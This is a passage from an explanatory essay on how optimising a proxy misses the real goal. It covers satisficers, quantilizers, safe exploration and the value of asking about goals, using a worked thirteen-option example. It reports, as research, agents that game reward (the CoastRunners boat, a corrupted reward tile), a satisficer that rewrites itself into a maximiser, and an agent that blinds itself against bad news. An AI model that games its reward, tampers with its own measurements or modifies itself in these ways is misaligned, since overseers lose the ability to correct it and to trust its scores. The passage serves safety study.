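Novelty search can still lead to the proxy peak, even though it doesn't follow the proxy while searching. It visits x = 7, but somebody has to choose which of the visited options to keep, and choosing by proxy score gives x = 9 again. In CoastRunners, a search for new behaviour might well find a boat that finishes the race. If the designers then kept the boat with the most points, they could still end up with the one that circles in the lagoon.

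More exploration can help even when the proxy is wrong. From x = 11, a better search of U raises the goal from 1 to 3. Wang and colleagues' query rewriter also did better once a new prompt pushed it to explore, at least by the only measure they had. But nothing in U shows whether more exploration will raise or lower the goal.

### Two kinds of exploration

"Exploration" can mean trying new options and scoring them with the proxy, or it can mean finding out more about the goal, for example by auditing an option or asking somebody what they wanted. Trying new options can fix an exploration failure, but it doesn't correct a misspecified proxy. The proxy can be corrected with information about the goal, though that information doesn't by itself move a search off a local peak that the proxy and the goal share.

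The climber at x = 2 is on such a peak, so it needs both kinds of exploration, and the order matters. If it audits its surroundings before exploring, it finds that U and V agree at every option from 0 to 6 and may conclude that the proxy is flawless. All the errors are at options it has not visited. If it explores first and moves to whatever scores highest, it ends up at x = 9, which is tied with x = 11 as the option where the proxy overrates the goal most.

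A better plan is to explore widely, then audit the options with the highest proxy scores before committing to one. In the row, these are x = 9, then x = 8, then x = 7 and x = 11 with equal scores. The four audits give 3, 6, 8 and 1, so they find the best option, x = 7. This works because the best option still has one of the highest proxy scores, even though it doesn't have the highest. In Wahi's proxy B, the best output has the second-highest score, so two audits would be enough.

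The time and effort that audits take limit this plan. In the maze experiments, checking the goal took almost no effort, because the computer could measure whether a robot had finished within five units of it. Novelty search checked every robot, and its successful runs in the hard maze took about 35,000 robots on average. If a person had spent one minute on each check, such a run would have taken nearly 15 weeks at 40 hours a week. Most problems for which people need a proxy are closer to the case where a person does the checking.

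Each new region a search explores also makes the earlier audits less informative, because they cover a smaller share of the options it might choose. If a search doubles its range without further audits, it gathers more information about U but has less evidence, relative to that range, of how far U can be trusted.

### Exploration that cannot be undone

When a simulated robot drives into a wall, nothing is damaged and the experimenters start the next trial. The failed trial is useful because it shows what doesn't work. Jueng's agent likewise fell into pits and started again at the corner of the grid. Outside a simulation, some mistakes are permanent, and the methods described above don't account for this.

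Novelty search is the most worrying of these exploration methods. Lehman and Stanley explain that, in their experiments with a two-legged robot, it rewards falling over in new ways, which is how the robot gets past falling and learns to walk. These falls would break a real robot. Even if each trial carried only a one in 10,000 risk of irreparable damage, the chance of completing 35,000 trials without any would be about 3 per cent.

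Research on safe exploration looks for ways to learn without such mistakes. In Island Navigation, one of the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues, the agent must reach its destination without ever entering the water, even during training. An agent that learns from reward alone finds out about the water only by entering it, so the environment also provides the distance to the nearest water as a warning.

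Another approach is to try an option only after proving that it is acceptable. The proof can use the limit on how fast a function changes, which was used earlier to prove that a peak was the highest. In the thirteen-option row, neighbours never differ by more than 3 in either U or V. Suppose that any option with a goal value below 1 causes permanent damage, as x = 0 and x = 12 would. If an option scores at least 4, its neighbours must score at least 1, so the climber can try a new option only if it is next to one that scores 4 or more. The results depend on where the climber starts and which function it measures.

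| Start | Measuring U | Measuring V |
|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | Tries 1 and 3, then has to stop | Tries 1 and 3, then has to stop |
| x = 6 | Tries 5 and everything from 7 to 12, with damage at 12 | Tries 5, 7, 8 and 9, and finds x = 7 |

The rule keeps a climber at x = 2 safe, but also stops it from leaving its peak. The valley at x = 4 and 5 is harmless, but the climber can't prove this without going there. A search has to pass through low scores to escape a peak, and a rule against low scores forbids this. Someone who insists on a guarantee may therefore have to accept an exploration failure.

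If the climber starts at x = 6 and measures the goal, the rule lets it find the best option and stops it well short of x = 12. If it measures the proxy, the same rule classifies x = 12 as safe because the score at x = 11 is 7, even though the goal value at x = 12 is 0. A safety limit on a proxy is only as reliable as the proxy, and here the limit fails in a region where the proxy had already gone wrong.

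Practising in a simulator avoids the damage but brings back misspecification, because a search can exploit the simulator's errors, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed. A more modest precaution is to prefer steps known to be reversible, such as a small trial before a general one. This limits the harm from a mistake only if somebody notices the mistake while the step can still be reversed, and a rising proxy score may hide it.

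Seeking information about the goal is often safer than testing plans by carrying them out, because a person can read a plan and object to it before it has any consequences. But people's judgements are less reliable for plans unlike any they have seen, and a search that explores widely produces more of these.

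## Satisficing and systems that trust their own score

The searches in the previous section looked for the highest score they could find. A satisficer instead searches until an option meets a set threshold, called its aspiration level, and then stops. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, introduced the idea in 1956 to describe how people and animals choose when they can't consider everything. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the example of someone who stops looking for an apartment when they find one that is good enough.

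In everyday cases, a satisficer's threshold often comes from a need. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) gives the example of an animal that has to eat about once every two days and so needs a feeding ground where it finds food at least half the time. The animal doesn't need to know what the best feeding ground offers.

### A stopping rule for learning

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi study an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options. Each option pays 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent doesn't know the probabilities. The standard satisficing rule is:

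1. Keep track of the average reward from each option.
2. While every average is below the aspiration level, choose at random.
3. Once at least one average is above the level, choose the option with the highest average.

The agent explores while every known option is below the level, then exploits. Apart from luck in the rewards, the length of the search depends on the share of options that are good enough. If that share is one in 100, it takes about 100 random picks to find one, whether there are a thousand options or a billion.

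Tamatsukuri and Takahashi improve on random exploration by giving each option the value

number of times tried × (average reward − aspiration level)

and always choosing the highest. Suppose option A has paid 0.4 on average over seven tries, and option B has paid 0.6 over two.

| Aspiration level | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −2.1 | −0.2 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | A |

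When neither option meets the level, the rule favours the one with fewer tries, which might still turn out well. When both meet it, the rule can favour the better-tested one even if its average is lower. The rule gives an untried option a value of zero, so an agent that already has an option above the level never tries a new one.

Each try changes an option's value, on average, by its true probability of reward minus the aspiration level. An option below that level therefore loses value until another overtakes it. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that the agent eventually chooses only options above the level, if there are any. A learner that picks the option with the highest average reward so far has no such guarantee. If the best option is unlucky in its first few tries, the learner may settle permanently on a worse one.

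Shinriki and colleagues show that the same rule amounts to estimating each option's reward as a weighted average of what the agent has observed and the aspiration level. The weight on the observations is the option's share of all tries so far. Suppose the aspiration level is 0.6 and an option averaged 0.3 over ten tries before the agent abandoned it. After 20 tries in total, its estimate is 0.45. After 100 it is 0.57, although the agent has learned nothing new about it. The estimate approaches 0.6 but never reaches it, so the agent will come back to the option unless it is satisfied with another.

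If no option meets the aspiration level, a satisficer never stops exploring. In Shinriki and colleagues' simulations, adjusting the level in response to the evidence reduced the resulting losses.

### The level that finds the best option

A satisficer finds the best option if its aspiration level lies between the values of the best and second-best options, because only the best one then meets that level.

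Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that, with the level halfway between the two, the agent's total expected loss compared with always choosing the best option stays below a fixed limit. For two options that pay with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, their formula gives a limit of about 50 rewards, however long the agent runs. An agent without such knowledge can expect losses that grow without limit, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tries. (The proof relies on some approximations, which Tamatsukuri and Takahashi acknowledge, but the losses in their simulations stayed within the limit.)

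The level is hard to set because it must lie below the best option's score but above every other option's, and the search is usually supposed to find this out. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call knowing such a level in advance a type of "cheating". They also suggest narrowing down the best score by running several agents in parallel with different levels. If one agent succeeds and the agent with the next level up fails, the best score lies between their levels. In a large space, however, the second agent may have failed only because it hasn't searched for long enough.

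Even with the right level, the agent finds only the top of the function it measures. In the thirteen-option row, the two highest scores on the proxy U are 9 and 8, so a level of 8.5 leads the agent to x = 9, where the goal V is only 3. No level on U singles out x = 7, because x = 8 and x = 9 both score higher.

### Stopping early on the thirteen options

Suppose the hill climber now stops as soon as its proxy score reaches the aspiration level. With a level of 4 and a start at x = 0, it stops at x = 2. The goal value there is 4, better than the 3 at the proxy's global maximum.

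With a level of 7 and a start at x = 5, the climber stops at x = 7, the true maximum, where no ordinary climb of U ended. From x = 12, the same climber moves to x = 11 and stops there, with a goal value of 1. The proxy score is 7 in both places, so the climber cannot detect whether stopping early has helped it or left it stuck at a poor point.

The next table gives results for a climber that starts at a random point and restarts from a new one whenever it gets stuck below its level.

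| Aspiration level | Where it can stop | Lowest V | Highest V | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 and 6 to 12 | 0 | 8 | 3.85 |
| 6 | 7 to 11 | 1 | 8 | 4.63 |
| 7 | 7, 8, 9 and 11 | 1 | 8 | 4.75 |
| 8 | 8 and 9 | 3 | 6 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 10 | never stops | – | – | – |

On average, every level from 4 to 8 does better than maximising the proxy. But raising the level from 8 to 9 cuts the average from 5 to 3, and the drop is not visible in the proxy scores. The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues addresses the same problem with a bound on the angle between proxy and goal, which also has to come from outside the proxy.

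Minami, Kono and Takahashi (2021) note in *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* that Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's satisficing rule resumes exploration if somebody raises the level or if the environment changes. At x = 11, though, the proxy score stays at 7 however badly the system does on the goal, so somebody who can see the goal would have to intervene.

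### Two objections from Armstrong

The climber in the table had a fixed way of searching. A more capable satisficer might consider many plans, and several of them might meet its level. Armstrong (2015), in *Defining a limited satisficer*, argues that the usual definition of a satisficer doesn't say which of these plans the agent will choose. Nothing in the definition requires the agent to make the least effort or disturb as little as possible, though people imagine that it would. One reader of the post gave the example of an agent that has to make ten paperclips. If a plan that also kills everyone is about as easy to find as one that doesn't, the agent may adopt whichever it finds first.

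Another reader replied to Armstrong that a satisficer is fully defined by a scoring function, a threshold and the order in which it considers plans. A well-behaved one would start with plans that need little effort and have few side effects, and work roughly upwards from there. To adjust the light in a room, it would consider the curtains long before launching a satellite to block the sun. This answers the objection about definition, but somebody still has to supply the order. If nobody can measure the side effects properly, the order depends on another proxy.

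Armstrong had made a second objection earlier. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level, where utility is a number that measures how much it prefers each outcome. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent will accept any action that brings its expected utility up to the level.
2. A maximiser of the same utility function would do at least as well as the satisficer, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser.
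3. For an agent that can rewrite itself, turning into a maximiser may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

A satisficer may well choose to become a maximiser. Armstrong concludes that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximisers unless they have very well-designed rules against becoming one.

A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer must become a maximiser to reach its target. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to the final, where she can accept 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer, Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below the 9 she wants. If she becomes a maximiser before the coin toss, she would refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected total to (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

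The example depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she could plan to refuse the first prize and would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong accepts this but does not find it very reassuring, because she would then already be acting like a maximiser.

The example also depends on whether the level of 9 applies to the expected number of paperclips or the actual number. If Sally's utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, her expected utility is 8.5 whatever she does in the final, so she has no reason to change. She would also be less reckless. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips gives an expected number of 10, which would satisfy an agent that wants an expected 9 but is practically worthless to an agent whose utility stops at 9. Armstrong counters that this second agent is just a maximiser with a bounded utility function. It might count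 its paperclips obsessively, since each count makes it a little more certain that it has 9.

Saying that a satisficer "wants" to become a maximiser is therefore too strong in most cases. A satisficer that already meets its threshold has no reason either to become a maximiser or to avoid becoming one. It also has no reason for or against building a separate maximiser, which might keep optimising after the threshold is met.

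### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more precise alternative called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a distribution of actions that people have reason to trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It then ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top 10 per cent, or some other fraction f.

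Choosing at random limits the harm that errors in the utility function can do. A quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction f of trusted actions makes no action more than 1/f times as likely as it is in the trusted distribution. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is also at most 1/f times that of an action drawn from the trusted distribution. Suppose one in a million of the trusted actions is catastrophic. Even if the catastrophic actions have the highest scores, a quantilizer that uses the top 1 per cent chooses one with a probability of at most one in 10,000, whereas a maximiser would be certain to choose one.

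*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the effect of f with a small example in which a system has three possible outputs.

| Output | Starting probability | Proxy reward | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Hack | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The paper uses the example to show how strong optimisation concentrates on the rare hack. A quantilizer on the same outputs would give these averages:

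| Fraction f | Average proxy reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the starting distribution) | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.04 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| 0.02 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At f = 0.5 the hack makes up only 4 per cent of the outputs, and acceptability is well above where it started. As f shrinks, the proxy reward keeps rising slightly while acceptability falls by more than half. Demski and Garrabrant worry about this pattern, in which lowering f seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

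They also ask where a trusted distribution would come from. In Wahi's proxy B, the overrated output makes up half of the starting distribution, so a quantilizer that sampled from the top half would produce only that output. On the thirteen options, a quantilizer that started from a uniform distribution and sampled from the top four scores would choose among x = 7, 8, 9 and 11. Its average goal value would be 4.5, better than the maximiser's 3, but it would still choose x = 11 a quarter of the time.

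*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) works out which assumptions justify the method. It models the goal as the proxy plus a hidden part that the designers left out, and assumes that the average hidden loss under the trusted distribution is at most k.

- If the hidden part can only be a loss, of any size, a quantilizer loses at most k/f on average, and no other method gives a better guarantee for the same proxy reward.
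- If hidden losses can't exceed some known amount, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the proxy or simply imitating the trusted distribution.
- If there can be hidden gains and losses of any size, only imitation gives a guarantee. Large gains may have offset large losses in the trusted distribution, and selecting by the proxy can keep the losses and drop the gains.

Carey thinks the third case is the most realistic for a fully autonomous system. He considers it an open question whether the first case fits any important narrower tasks.

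MIRI offers a partial answer to the worry that a satisficer will build a maximiser. Humans very rarely hand a task over to a maximiser. If this action is rare enough in the trusted distribution, a quantilizer will also rarely take it, however well it scores. The argument would fail if the distribution were not based on human behaviour. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform starting distribution among the decision rules it studies.

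MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers are also weak over long sequences of decisions. An agent that chooses from the top 10 per cent of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely, so the limit on harm becomes nearly useless. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows that the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. *Quantilization*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

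Best-of-n, however, is a method developers already use that comes close to a quantilizer. The system can choose only from the n outputs it draws, so no output becomes more than n times as likely as before. The limit on harm is therefore the same as for a quantilizer with f = 1/n. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n also comes close to the highest reward possible for a given divergence from the original model. That reward may still be a proxy, and the paper shows that errors in it do more harm as developers relax the penalty for diverging from the original model.

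### Aspirations without a maximum

Quantilizers still rank actions by a single score. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Dima, Fischer and colleagues design agents that don't try to raise any score. The user chooses several quantities and specifies which combinations of their expected totals are acceptable. For example, the user might accept any mix of apples and oranges that adds up to ten pieces and costs at most ten euros in total.

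At each step, the agent works out which totals it can still achieve after each possible action. It then picks an action, or a random mixture of actions, that keeps the expected totals within the acceptable range, and adjusts the target for the next step. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will succeed if the instruction is feasible. The proof requires a finite environment that never returns to an earlier state, and a correct model of that environment.

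Many plans usually meet the target, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them, such as avoiding drastic changes to its surroundings. This partly answers Armstrong's complaint about undefined behaviour. But the quantities can be misspecified like any other proxy. If the agent were told to achieve an expected proxy score of 7 on the thirteen options, both x = 7 and x = 11 would comply. The result would depend entirely on whether the other criteria favoured the right one.

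In *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) reserve the word "maximiser" for an agent that takes a function and searches for its highest point. Some critics say that every agent maximises something, to which they reply that one can always invent a function after the fact that the agent's choice maximises. Their distinction is reasonable here because Goodharting comes from the search. They don't yet have an answer for an agent that gets others to maximise on its behalf, and they leave that problem outside the scope of their project.

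### What it is worth to ask

All these designs change how hard a system optimises its score. Systems can also differ in how confident they are that the score is right. A self-satisfied system judges its success only by its own proxy and is certain that the proxy is correct.

Suppose a system knows both rows of the thirteen-option table but isn't sure which one people want. It gives probability q to the goal being V and 1 − q to the goal being U. If it has to choose immediately, x = 9 has an expected value of

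9(1 − q) + 3q = 9 − 6q.

This is the best available choice for any q up to 1/4. If the system could find out first which row was right, it would choose x = 9 if the answer was U and x = 7 if the answer was V. Its expected value would then be

9(1 − q) + 8q = 9 − q.

The difference, 5q, is the most that the system should be willing to pay for the answer.

| q | Best choice now | Expected value now | Expected value after finding out | Worth of the answer |
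|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x = 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.01 | x = 9 | 8.94 | 8.99 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | x = 9 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | x = 8 or 9 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | x = 7 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| 1 | x = 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

A system that is certain about its goal (q = 0) expects to gain nothing from learning more about it, whether or not the system is right. It therefore won't give up anything to find out, even though it is a maximiser and may search U as thoroughly as possible.

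U and V differ at every option from 7 to 12, so a single audit of the goal at any of them shows which row is correct and is worth the full 5q. An audit at any option from 0 to 6 is worth nothing, because the two rows agree there.

People can also volunteer the information. Suppose they send a message that is 1,000 times as likely if the goal is V as if it is U. A system that started at q = 0.01 would raise its estimate to about 0.91 and switch to x = 7. One that started at q = 0 would conclude that the message was a mistake and stay at zero, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

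A system with a small positive q may still not ask. If the goal really is V, the answer is worth 5 to the people concerned, because it raises the goal value the system achieves from 3 to 8. At q = 0.01, the system's expected gain from the answer is only 0.05, so it would not ask if asking lowered the value by even 0.1. An ordinary reinforcement learner, such as Jueng's agent, doesn't represent this doubt. It treats the reward as the goal and behaves as if q were zero.

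A high aspiration level can lead a satisficer to ask about its goal, but only if it has some doubt about what the goal is. A satisficer that is certain U is the goal never asks about V, even if an aspiration level of 10 on U leaves it unsatisfied and exploring forever. A satisficer that has doubts may still not ask if it is already satisfied. Suppose q is 0.1 and the aspiration level is an expected value of 8. Choosing x = 9 gives 8.4, so the system stops there, although learning the answer to a question about its goal would add 0.5. If the level were 8.6, no choice of x would be good enough without asking first.

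### Tampering with the reading

A system might also get a high score by interfering with the instrument that measures it, which researchers call wireheading. Wireheading is easy to confuse with self-satisfaction because in both cases the system has a high score that means little.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes experiments in which the reward signal is faulty from the start. An agent moves around a grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each with a reward of 0.9. One other tile has a true reward of 0, but the agent observes a reward of 1 there. A Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. A quantilizing agent observed about as much reward but earned much more true reward, though its results varied more between runs.

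Random choice helps more when most of the high observed rewards are accurate. A quantilizing agent that picks at random among all the tiles with high observed rewards would get an average true reward of 0.45 with one goal tile and 0.72 with four, according to a rough calculation that ignores travel time.

At x = 9 in the thirteen-option row, the instrument works correctly. The proxy score really is 9, but U is the wrong function. Protecting the instrument would solve the faulty-tile problem, as it would have with Wu and Tang's models, but it wouldn't move a system away from x = 9.

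Tampering can also protect a system from bad news. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, someone considers a satisficer that must also keep its expected utility from ever falling below its required level. Once satisfied, such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off, because its estimate can't fall without new information. A self-satisfied system doesn't need to do this, because it can keep observing everything around it, including people's complaints, without ever changing its view of the goal.

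### When the right goal is not on the list

Making a system uncertain about its proxy helps only if its candidate goals include the right one. The calculation above met this condition because V was one of the two candidates.

Suppose instead that the system has never thought of V. It considers U and an alternative, A, which is the same as U except that it scores x = 9 at 7 instead of 9, so its highest point is x = 8. The system thinks U and A are equally likely and audits x = 9. It assumes that audit errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

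The audit gives 3, which is much too low for either candidate but about 22,000 times as likely under A as under U. The system now assigns a probability of more than 99.99 per cent to A being the goal, and it moves to x = 8, where V is 6.

That is an improvement on 3, but the system is now almost certain of another wrong goal. U and A agree at every option except x = 9, so an audit anywhere else can't change the probabilities it assigns to them. If it audited x = 7 and measured the true maximum of 8, it would treat the result as a measurement error because both candidates give a value of 7 there. Learning which of the two is right is now worth less than 0.0001 to it.

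A more careful system would detect that something was wrong, because if A were the goal, an audit at x = 9 would give 3 or less only about once in 30,000 tries. It could then set aside some probability for a goal outside its list. But an unspecified goal doesn't rank the options, so the system can't use it to calculate where to go or what an answer would be worth. It would need another rule for when none of its candidate goals fits, such as asking a person or going back to a familiar option. Somebody has to build in that rule beforehand, without knowing which goal is missing.
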